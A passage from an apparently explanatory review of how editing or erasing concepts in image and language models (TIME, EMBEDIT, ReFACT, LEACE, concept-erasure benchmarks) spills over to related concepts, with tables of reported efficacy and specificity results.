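|---|---|---|
| Robin, eagle, penguin | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turtle | 1 | 1.3 |
| Bat, dog, horse, trout | 0 | 0.3 |

The average beak score is now 0.5 both for animals with feathers and for animals without them. The birds' scores fell by half a point, and the dog's rose by about a third of a point. The variance of the beak scores fell by 60%, as the squared correlation between beaks and feathers implies.

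The erasure also has an unwanted effect on the four animals with beaks. They all used to score 1, so the score gave no information about which of them had feathers. Now it separates the turtle from the birds. Making the averages equal over all animals doesn't make them equal within a smaller group, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this overall standard with one that applies within each group.

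Another method, SPLINCE, removes a feature's linear traces while preserving the vectors' covariance with something the editor wants to keep. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes both LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of a more general scheme. In the example with two features, SPLINCE only multiplies the remainder, y − 0.6z, by about 1.56. This restores the remainder's covariance with the original y but leaves their correlation at 0.8, so it doesn't recover the lost information. SPLINCE might do better in a real model, which has many more numbers to work with.

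Few people who edit models want to remove as much as LEACE does. Someone who wants featherless ducks presumably still wants feathers on geese, and may not mind if a duck's beak remains a clue that it ought to have feathers. But the calculation is relevant to the prediction that side effects follow correlation when correlation and dependency differ. The 36% loss is the same in both directions, so removing y would affect z just as much. The people in Love's experiment, by contrast, treated a robin's flying as dependent on its wings but not the other way around. Covariances are symmetrical, so a method that uses only covariances can't reproduce this asymmetry. If editing a model does have asymmetrical side effects, the asymmetry must come from something else, such as the way later layers use the features.

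### Overlap with a reason and overlap by accident

Two concepts' vectors can overlap because the concepts share features. Roses and poppies both have petals, grow in gardens and are often red, and a model that represents these features in the same way for both flowers will give them similar vectors. Vectors can also overlap by accident. The word vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. A model can use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but unrelated features then interfere slightly with one another.

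A single accidental overlap is usually small. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative, which would shift an unrelated word by about 3% of the gap under TIME's formula. But each edit can shift a great many unrelated words, and the shifts add up over many edits. Because they partly cancel out, 100 unrelated edits would move a typical word about ten times as far as one edit, or about 33% of a gap.

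Overlap from shared features and accidental overlap have different consequences for editing. If roses and poppies overlap because they share features, the spillover should land where people would expect it and reappear if the model is retrained from a different random start. It would also be hard to remove, because the same overlap lets the model generalize across flowers. If roses overlap with trucks by accident, a retrained model would probably have different accidental overlaps, and a bigger model might have fewer. The entanglement coefficient (κ), the share of a concept's region in activation space that other concepts also occupy, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of overlap.

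### How mixed are neurons?

In late 2026, researchers were arguing about how much accidental overlap language models have. The argument is mostly about neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward blocks. They matter for ROME because each entry of its key is the activation of one neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. ROME adjusts these fixed vectors, mainly those of the neurons that are unusually active for the Space Needle, so part of the change also affects how the model processes any other text that activates the same neurons.

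For several years, most researchers thought neurons were a poor place to look for meaning. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) held that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. A well-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread this evidence. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He cautions that these figures depend on what counts as one job or two.

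Cammarata describes the meanings of neurons as growing outward rather than staying narrow. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he trained smaller versions of an image-recognition model, they had one neuron for many kinds of car where bigger versions had several, but they didn't pack unrelated things together to save space. If this is right, editing one kind of car should affect other cars more in a smaller model than in a bigger one, but it shouldn't affect roses more.

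Two other papers from November 2026 partly support him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) studied a newer Qwen model and found that most neurons have either one function or one that matters far more than the rest, although some have several functions with none dominant. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. It also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

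The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, but spillover depends on whether the same neuron is active on other occasions, for other subjects. A low figure should therefore not reassure editors much. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a clear meaning, yet changing it to rename the program could still affect what the model says about the Gospel's writer. The two share a name, but people asked to list things similar to a password cracker would be unlikely to think of an evangelist.

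The cat-and-car neuron may be another such case. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share. So even if models contain little accidental overlap, people's similarity judgments could miss some concepts that an edit affects.

The news report also describes objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Cammarata himself calls his view a working hypothesis.

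Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

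Spillover probably depends more on the share of neurons a word uses than on the number. If two unrelated words each used a random 21.5% of the neurons, then 21.5% of the neurons used by one would also be used by the other. By this rough measure, accidental overlap falls as models grow, though it's far from negligible. Kozlowski and Boutyline's steering experiments are consistent with this, since side effects were much smaller in the larger model, but the intended effects were smaller too. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% claim, which matters most here.

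Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, his claim may not apply to TIME's edits to image models, because TIME changes matrices that read the text encoder's output vectors, which aren't neurons in his sense. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in the neurons of a well-trained model but expects something like it in the vectors passed between layers. The text encoder's output vectors are more like those vectors than like neurons. Accidental spillover, for instance from roses to trucks, therefore seems more likely after an edit like TIME's than after one like ROME's, although nobody has compared the two directly.

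### From one layer to a whole model

The formulas give the change in the output of one matrix. The model does a lot more computation before it produces a picture or an answer, so the formulas alone don't give the change in either.

In Stable Diffusion, the softmax that produces the attention weights responds unevenly to changes in the keys. If two words match a region equally well, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one word's score by 2 changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12, but raising it by another 2 only changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. The same change to a key can therefore have a large effect in one picture and almost none in another. Keys affect where in the picture a word has influence, and values affect what it contributes there. TIME changes both in all 16 cross-attention layers, which the model uses at each of its 50 denoising steps. A slight blue tint at an early step could disappear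 later or lead the model to draw a different flower.

A word's vector depends on the rest of the prompt, so the cosine between "poppies" and "roses" varies from prompt to prompt. A poppy might therefore stay red in "a poppy field" but turn blue in "a vase of poppies and roses".

The biggest gap is probably the assumption that moving 73% of the way has 73% of the effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this can fail badly in language models. He trained a single vector that, when added to a model's activations, steered it toward a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered a model toward its own task but, when added together, steered it toward a third, unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, so they don't show how often ordinary edits behave this way. Still, a poppy that receives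 most of a push toward blue could in principle turn blue, stay red or change in some way unrelated to color.

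## What happens when an image model's default color, shape or type is changed?

Measuring how many poppies turn blue when someone edits roses to be blue requires generating images and counting. Orgad and colleagues did this with TIMED, their test set of 147 edits, which include making dogs green, pizzas square and pedestals wooden, and turning bears into polar bears. Each edit has five related prompts whose images should change and five neighboring prompts whose images shouldn't. They used CLIP to judge 24 images per prompt.

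Before scoring the edits, the researchers checked that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw each requested feature when prompted for it explicitly. They dropped an edit if CLIP recognized the feature in fewer than 80% of those images, which left 104 edits. This is fair to the editing method, which isn't meant to teach the model new things, but it excludes the combinations that the model drew worst. Even among the remaining edits, those whose features the unedited model was better at drawing when prompted explicitly tended to work better (a correlation of 0.73).

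| | Unedited model, plain prompts | Edited model, plain prompts | Unedited model, new feature requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | – |

CLIP scored nearly a third of the neighbors' images as closer to "a green cat" than to "a cat", up from a tenth before the edits. The new feature became 78 percentage points more common for the edited prompts, 57 points for the related prompts and 22 points for the neighbors.

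Two standard measures of image quality, based on 30,000 ordinary captions, barely changed after editing. As with Meng's language models, the damage appears only in tests of neighboring concepts.

### Can a weaker edit spare the neighbors?

Raising λ to hold the weights closer to their old values kept the goats off the beach but lost some of the cows. Results for eight other edits, which Orgad and colleagues used to choose their settings, suggest that this is often a bad bargain:

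| λ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered generality by 18.5 points and raised specificity by about 1 point, a gain that could easily be chance with so few edits. λ has little effect until it is large, which suggests that the model's word vectors are much longer than 1, the length assumed in the earlier calculation for roses and poppies.

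Neighboring concepts change more when many edits are made at once. When the researchers applied 82 edits together, efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47%. Some of that drop may come from conflicts between test items rather than spillover. TIMED contains edits that make both plinths and pedestals wooden, but it also uses pedestals as a neighbor that should stay the same when plinths change. If both edits are in the same model, a pedestal that correctly becomes wooden is scored as a failure.

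### Gender defaults for professions

Orgad and colleagues also used TIME to change which gender the model draws when a prompt names only a profession. They wanted half of the people to be women and half men, so they searched for a separate λ for each of 35 professions. These are the percentages of women in images from new prompts, such as "a CEO laughing":

| Profession | Before editing | Edited alone | All 35 edited together |
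|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Hairdresser | 72.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% | 83.3% |

Some edits went too far and made most teachers men. Others did little, such as the edit for nurses, which reduced the share of women from 100% to 92%. On a scale where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and 1 means everyone has the same gender, the average imbalance fell from 0.57 to 0.28 when each profession was edited in its own copy of the model. It fell only to 0.48 when all the edits were made in one copy, because they interfered with one another.

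The interference was strongest between professions with the same stereotypical gender, such as developers and CEOs. Part of this pattern may come from how much each profession could still change, rather than from spillover between similar concepts. An edit that adds women could change CEOs a lot, because only 4% were women, but it could hardly change housekeepers, because 99% already were.

The edits mostly did not change what explicit requests produced. After edits that shifted the default toward men, prompts that asked for a woman in the profession still produced a woman 99.7% of the time.

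Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, tried to stop the interference by adding protective terms for concepts that the editor lists, like the term for poppies in the earlier calculation. Their method changes the professions in small steps, checks the images after each one, and adds a profession to the protected list once its proportions are within five points of the target. This should keep later edits from undoing earlier ones, but it doesn't directly protect professions that aren't on the list.

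Newer image models still have strong gender defaults, and these differ between models, so an edit tuned on one model could push another in the wrong direction. According to *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Qwen's image model drew every surgeon as a man, while the FLUX model drew 77% of them as women. Both drew every nurse as a woman. In FLUX, the share of cardiologists drawn as men ranged from 43% to 96%, depending on the words used to describe the type of portrait.

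Some recent methods do not change the model's weights. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) shifts a prompt's vectors before FLUX generates the image, and *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) steers Stable Diffusion models in a similar way. Neither makes a lasting edit, so they offer little evidence about whether such edits have spillover effects.

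### Changing only the word "rose"

An edit that changes only the word embedding for "rose" has no effect on prompts for poppies. A word embedding is the fixed vector that the text encoder looks up for each token before it takes the rest of the prompt into account. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) presents a method called EMBEDIT, which adjusts the 768 numbers in this vector until the encoder's output for "rose" is close to its original output for "blue rose".

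The researchers had reason to think that these vectors already encode color. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the embeddings of 100 red and 100 yellow objects, and it identified the color of the rest 90% of the time.

Since EMBEDIT changes no other weights, a prompt without the edited word produces exactly the same image as before from the same noise. Yet on Stable Diffusion 1.4, specificity fell from 88.6% to 77.1%. If that guarantee holds, the whole drop must come from neighboring prompts that contain an edited word or part of one. For example, after He and colleagues changed "ice cream" to strawberry ice cream, "a bucket of ice" also came out reddish. Here the change spread through a shared word, so "face cream" might turn pink too.

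The same guarantee makes the method's generality score hard to interpret. EMBEDIT can't extend the green-dog edit to puppies or chihuahuas, as Orgad's test requires, because those prompts don't contain the token for "dog". He and colleagues' sample entry, which turns bears into polar bears, avoids the problem because all five of its related prompts, such as "a bear on beach" and "cubist bear", contain the word "bear". They also say they removed "puppy" because it doesn't mean the same as "dog", but this comes from their discussion of a test of many successive edits, and it's unclear whether they did the same for single edits.

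A rough calculation suggests that most of the single-edit prompts also contained the edited word. It assumes that prompts with the word succeeded 94.7% of the time, as explicit requests to the unedited model did, and that prompts without it stayed at the unedited model's 12.0%. About 85% of the prompts would then have to contain the word for EMBEDIT to reach its reported generality of 82.7%. The score is therefore mainly evidence that a blue rose stays blue in a painting or on a beach, and it provides little evidence about whether the change carries over to other words.

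That's enough for someone who wants blue roses and doesn't care whether "floribunda", a type of rose, also produces blue flowers. But even the plural "roses" may need its own edit if the model has a separate embedding for it. EMBEDIT avoids most spillover by giving up the carry-over between similar concepts, so its results don't show that a model can change every kind of rose and nothing else.

He and colleagues also tested 77 edits made one after another in the same model. EMBEDIT reached 96.6% efficacy and 69.9% specificity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the same procedure with TIME reduced the model's output to visual noise. The researchers had started with 104 edits and removed 27 they considered unsuitable, including blue bananas, blue sunflowers, purple trees and square pizzas. Some were ambiguous or clashed with other edits, but the researchers also objected to surreal changes that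 the model struggled to draw. These surreal edits are the most relevant to whether a typical feature can change on its own.

In one of the failures that He and colleagues show, an edit meant to turn mushrooms purple also made them lose their mushroom shape. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of purple mushrooms.

### Changes to the rest of the thing

TIMED would miss most failures of this kind because it only uses CLIP to test whether an image matches "a purple mushroom" better than "a mushroom". A purple blob might well pass that test.

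In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) found similar problems with people's faces. Their method applies ROME's formula to one layer of the text encoder, changing 0.24% of the model's weights. When they used it to add glasses to a celebrity, the whole face changed. TIME preserved the face better, but its overall scores were worse than ReFACT's.

In another experiment, Arad and colleagues edited a model so that "a doctor" would produce a female doctor, using a picture of a female doctor as the target. The edited model's doctors were women, but they also had much the same haircut, hair color, skin color and pose. The target picture differed from the average picture of a doctor in many ways besides gender, and the edit apparently copied several of them. A written target such as "a female doctor" worked better because it doesn't specify details such as hair.

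ReFACT did carry over to different words, so that an edit to "a cat" also affected "kitten", and an edit to "apple" affected "Granny Smith". It had higher generality than TIME on TIMED, and slightly higher specificity:

| Model and study | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Orgad and colleagues | TIME | 88.1% | 69.0% | 90.1% | 68.3% |
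| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Arad and colleagues | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 95.7% | 76.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Arad and colleagues | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 95.7% | 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, He and colleagues | TIME | 87.2% | 69.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, He and colleagues | EMBEDIT | 93.2% | 82.7% | 88.6% | 77.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, He and colleagues | TIME | 81.0% | 51.4% | 94.2% | 79.4% |
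| Stable Diffusion XL, He and colleagues | EMBEDIT | 92.9% | 77.9% | 94.2% | 87.7% |

Arad's team used a newer version of CLIP as the judge, which is probably why the same unedited model scores 95.7% in their study and about 90% in the others. The drop in specificity is therefore a better comparison than the final score. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, specificity falls by about 20 to 22 points for TIME, 17 for ReFACT and 12 for EMBEDIT.

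In the study by He, both drops were smaller on Stable Diffusion XL, a bigger model. But TIME's edits also carried over less on that model, so it may simply have changed less. EMBEDIT's results are more encouraging because its efficacy stayed about the same.

Arad and colleagues also built a test set, RoAD, for replacing a whole person or object, such as making someone else the Prince of Wales or making apples look like avocados. On RoAD, ReFACT's specificity was 95.4%, against 99.4% for the unedited model. This 4-point drop is much smaller than the 17-point drop on TIMED, so replacing a whole thing might affect its neighbors less than changing one of its features. But the neighbors in the two test sets also differ, and a faint green tint on a cat may change CLIP's answer more easily than a slight resemblance to Prince William.

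Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) went further in this direction in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, testing up to 300 edits that each replace a concept with one of its close neighbors. These edits can't show whether one feature can change alone, because nearly everything about the thing is supposed to change.

### Attribute edits on newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. Some newer systems use one model both to answer questions and to draw. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether editing such a model to write that apples are blue also makes it draw blue apples. They made 964 edits to color, material, shape, size and pattern in three of these models, using three editing methods designed for language models.

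The edited models gave the new answer in text for 34% to 55% of the attribute edits, but only 5.7% to 13.4% of their images showed the new feature. When Gao and colleagues had a model write out its information about the object before drawing it, the range for images rose to 7.4% to 27.4%. With this added step, size changes were the easiest to produce in images and shape changes the hardest.

The researchers traced the problem to the connection between the part of a model that handles language and the part that draws. In one of the three models, this connection preserved only about a third of the change an edit made to the language part's output. A model can therefore store "apples are blue" in a form that affects its sentences but hardly its pictures, so it is harder to say that the model has a single concept of an apple to edit.

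Gao and colleagues didn't measure whether pears or cherries changed too. If they had, a low success rate would make the result hard to interpret, because an edit that rarely turns apples blue will rarely turn cherries blue either.

### Does spillover follow similarity and shared features?

TIME gives some support to the prediction that spillover falls with distance. The new feature spread most to related prompts and less to neighbors, and ordinary captions were almost unaffected. But many of the related prompts contain the edited word, and the ordinary captions were scored differently. TIMED also has no distant concepts to compare with the close ones. All five neighbors of the dog are animals, so the test can't show whether a truck turns green less often than a wolf. EMBEDIT doesn't fit the prediction, because wolves and trucks are equally unaffected unless their prompts contain an edited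 word. The prediction can therefore hold only for edits to weights that many words share.

There is even less evidence for the prediction that a feature shared with many neighbors is harder to change in one concept than a distinctive feature is. Orgad, Arad and He report averages over whole test sets and don't sort the edits by how typical the old feature was or how many neighbors had it. No one else appears to have published such an analysis.

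A study comparing these edits with human judgments looks feasible. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) released their code with instructions for running it on the 104 edits, and each edit takes less than half a second. Researchers could ask people which neighboring concepts share each old feature. They could then compare edits like turning ferns purple, where most other plants share the original green, with edits like turning panthers purple, where few other big cats share the original black. They could also collect similarity ratings for the 520 pairs of an edited concept and a neighbor, and test whether closer neighbors change more. Generating the images would take most of the computing time.

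The comparison would still be limited. Many of the 104 edits, such as making Harry Potter female or having Taco Bell serve sushi, don't involve typical features of a category. The rest might be too few to separate the effects of typicality, shared features and similarity, especially since similar concepts tend to share more features.

### Blue roses aren't roses without red

All of these edits replace one value with another. A rose has to have some color, so TIME needs a destination prompt that names a new one. Even removing a zebra's stripes would mean choosing another coat, perhaps a plain brown one, which would make the zebra look more like a horse. The psychologists mostly asked about things that lack a feature, and the predictions about ducks without feathers and jackets without buttons are also about removal, so the TIMED results don't test those predictions.

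The scoring can detect that blue has spread to poppies, but it could also easily miss that they have stopped being red. If an edit meant to make roses blue turned a poppy white, CLIP would probably still rate that poppy as closer to an ordinary poppy than to a blue one.

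## What happens to related concepts when an image model is made to forget one?

Concept erasure changes an image model to stop it from depicting a whole concept. Developers mostly want to erase sexual or violent images and the styles of particular artists, but researchers often test the method on ordinary concepts such as horses. Erasing horses removes all of a horse's features at once, so it can't show whether a model could lose the mane but keep the hooves. It does test how much concepts overlap. If a model draws donkeys using much of what it uses to draw horses, erasing horses should also make its donkeys worse.

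### Five thousand prompts

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE from 79 everyday objects. Each object appears with or without a size (small, medium or large), a color (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each object therefore has 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056. The researchers erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with six methods and generated four images per prompt. They then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures to check what the images showed.

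Before erasure, about 92% of the images contained the requested object. Afterward, concepts that should have disappeared still appeared 23% to 35% of the time, and concepts that should have stayed appeared only 53% to 68% of the time. Erasure did more damage to concepts closer to the erased one, whether closeness was measured by CLIP's text vectors or by the number of attributes that differed. Erasing "red car" harmed red buses, and in an example from Saha and colleagues, none of the six edited models could draw a blue chair after erasing "blue couch". Their averages don't separate red buses from blue ones, so the damage could have spread through the color, what cars and buses have in common, or both.

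The attributes of erased objects also appeared on other objects. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that could no longer draw benches sometimes drew a wooden bird. Such mistakes occurred in about 36% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 62% of images after erasure. This is probably weak evidence about typical features, because the prompt asked for something wooden and the bird was the only object left.

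Erasing "vehicle" usually left models able to generate cars and bicycles, and an erased concept can return when a prompt only hints at it. In both cases the erasure fails to generalize, which is a different problem from spillover, where erasing one concept damages others that should have been kept.

### Similar things and things named together

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, separate two groups that are easy to confuse. If someone erases "cat", then kittens and tabbies should go too, while tigers and cheetahs should stay. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts and covers similar-looking things, artists with similar styles, and pairs that people often name together, such as the sun and the moon. These are the percentages of images in which CLIP recognized a concept that should have stayed:

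| Method | Similar-looking things | Similar artists | Things named together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

UCE, which Gandikota and colleagues also used to balance the gender of professions, did the least damage. But it also erased the least, since CLIP still recognized the erased object in 42% of its images, compared with 8% to 25% for the other methods.

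Even when the right animal appeared, it often looked worse, with misplaced body parts or blurred details. Eleven people compared images of unerased concepts from the original model and the UCE-edited one. They preferred the original model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions.

SEE and EraseBench support the prediction that spillover falls with distance, but they leave open which kind of distance matters. On the whole, erasing a concept degraded things named together with it about as much as things that look like it. Things named together can have few features in common, as with a lock, one of the erased concepts, and a key. A measure based only on shared features would miss such cases. Neither benchmark used people's similarity ratings, so the evidence supports the prediction for distance in general more than for distance as people judge it.

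### Measuring overlap inside the model

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tried to measure the overlap directly. They record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through the 50 denoising steps, and average it over the whole picture. Each prompt then gives one vector. The vectors of all prompts that produce a horse make up the horse's region, and the researchers thicken every region by including everything within a distance ρ of it. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the horse's region that other concepts also occupy:

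κ = vol(horse's region ∩ all other regions) / vol(horse's region)

Here vol means volume and ∩ means overlap. κ is 0 when none of the horse's region is shared and 1 when all of it is.

Computing such volumes in a space with so many dimensions isn't practical, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples:

1. They collect 50 vectors each for the horse, ten related candidates such as pony and zebra, and three unrelated things such as a cactus. The prompts differ only in the name of the concept.
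2. They average each concept's vectors and measure the distances between all the averages. A candidate counts as a neighbor if its distance to the horse falls within the smallest quarter of those distances.
3. They set ρ to the median distance between two horse vectors.
4. The estimate of κ is the share of the 50 horse vectors that have some neighbor's vector within ρ.

For the horse, κ is 0.81. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse vectors, ponies bring the total to 81%, and five more neighbors add nothing. The castle has six neighbors, including palaces and cathedrals, but each covers only 5% to 12% of its vectors, and κ is 0.27. κ depends a lot on when it is measured. At denoising step 10, the castle's κ is 0.77, nearly as high as the horse's 0.80. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of concepts rather than the exact values, because the ranking changes less.

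### Thirteen ways to erase a concept

Wang and colleagues then erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles with 13 methods. Some methods change the weights with a formula, as TIME does, some train the model further, and others leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation. CLIP labeled each image with one of 65 concepts. In the table below, "target erased" is how often CLIP didn't label an image as the target when the prompt named it. The last two columns give CLIP's accuracy on other concepts as a percentage of its accuracy before erasure.

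| Method | Type | Target erased | Neighbors kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Formula | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| RECE | Formula | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| ESD | Training | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| SalUn | Training | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| EraseDiff | Training | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | Training | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| TRUST | Training | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
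| AdvUnlearn | Training | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| STEREO | Training | 98.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
| SEOT | While drawing | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| SAeUron | While drawing | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| SLD | While drawing | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SAFREE | While drawing | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |

(Wang and colleagues' own summary gives STEREO 99.8% for erasure, but its scores for the five targets average 98.5%. SAeUron's averages leave out the castle.)

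No method averaged both more than 90% on erasure and more than 80% on neighbors. However, SEOT and AdvUnlearn exceeded both thresholds for the castle, and ESD did for the snake, one of five targets that the researchers added later. There may be more exceptions, because only seven of the 13 methods have published scores for each target. UCE's scores varied so much between targets that it may well have exceeded both thresholds on some of them.

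All 13 methods harmed neighbors more than unrelated concepts, which is the clearest support so far for the prediction about distance. SEE suggests more harm to unrelated concepts, though. UCE kept 99% of them in this study, but in SEE it kept only about two-thirds of everything that should have stayed, most of which had little to do with the erased concept. SEE's prompts are longer and include unusual colors and materials, which may make them easier to disrupt.

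### When the neighbors are kinds of the target

STEREO did by far the most damage. It first searches for made-up words that still bring the erased concept back, and then suppresses everything those words have in common. It's also Wang and colleagues' main evidence that damage grows with κ. Its scores for all ten targets, including the five added ones, are:

| Target | κ | Neighbors | Neighbors kept |
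|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0% |
| Snake | 0.37 | Anaconda, boa, cobra, garter snake, king snake, python, rattlesnake | 25.1% |
| Fish | 0.52 | Bass, cod, eel, herring, mackerel, salmon, trout, tuna | 23.2% |
| Tree | 0.63 | Cedar, cypress, maple, oak, pine, spruce | 26.6% |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | Birdwing, dragonfly, fritillary, monarch, moth, red admiral, swallowtail | 19.2% |
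| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.8% |
| Car | 0.83 | Convertible, coupe, hatchback, minivan, sedan, SUV, van | 16.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.8% |

The rank correlation between κ and the share of neighbors kept is −0.81, but this is weaker support than it looks because all five of the dog's neighbors are dogs. Someone who erases dogs presumably wants to erase labradors and beagles too, so the 1.8% is mostly a sign that the erasure carried over as it should. ESD kept 93.5% of the dog's neighbors, so the edited model could still draw labradors. Wang and colleagues count this as good preservation, but under EraseBench's rules it would be a failure to erase.

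This problem could explain the trend among the original five targets. None of the castle's neighbors is a kind of castle, one of the cat's five is a kitten, more than half of the horse's are horses, most of the bear's are bears, and all of the dog's are dogs. STEREO's scores fall in the same order, from castle to dog. The mix of neighbors can't fully explain the scores, because the snake's neighbors are all snakes and STEREO kept 25% of them. But for the added targets, too, a low score mostly measures forgetting that should carry over to the neighbors.

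Castles and cats make a fairer comparison. On average, the six methods with scores for both erased 94% of castles and kept 75% of their neighbors, but erased only 82% of cats and kept 68% of their neighbors. Cats, which have the higher κ (0.77, against 0.27 for castles), were harder to erase, and fewer of their neighbors were kept. Wang and colleagues would expect this, but the comparison covers only two concepts, and the difference in neighbors is small given the gap in κ.

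The results for newer models are thinner. On Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers tested three targets with ESD:

| Target | κ | Target erased | Neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

On FLUX, which processes text and image together, the estimate of κ was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it can't be used to rank concepts there. Spillover still occurred. ESD kept only 41% of the castle's neighbors on FLUX, compared with 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 85% on XL, even though it erased castles slightly less well on FLUX. It kept 95% to 99% of unrelated concepts. The researchers had to adapt ESD to each model, so these results don't prove that newer models are more fragile, but they give no reason to think newer models are safer.

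None of this really tests the prediction that concepts in crowded regions are damaged more than isolated ones at the same distance from the erased concept. That prediction is about the surroundings of the concepts that remain, such as the deer and the camel, whereas κ describes the surroundings of the erased horse. κ is also an imperfect measure of crowding, because a single very close neighbor can make it high. Mares alone account for nearly all of the horse's κ. A link between κ and damage may therefore be just another effect of distance.

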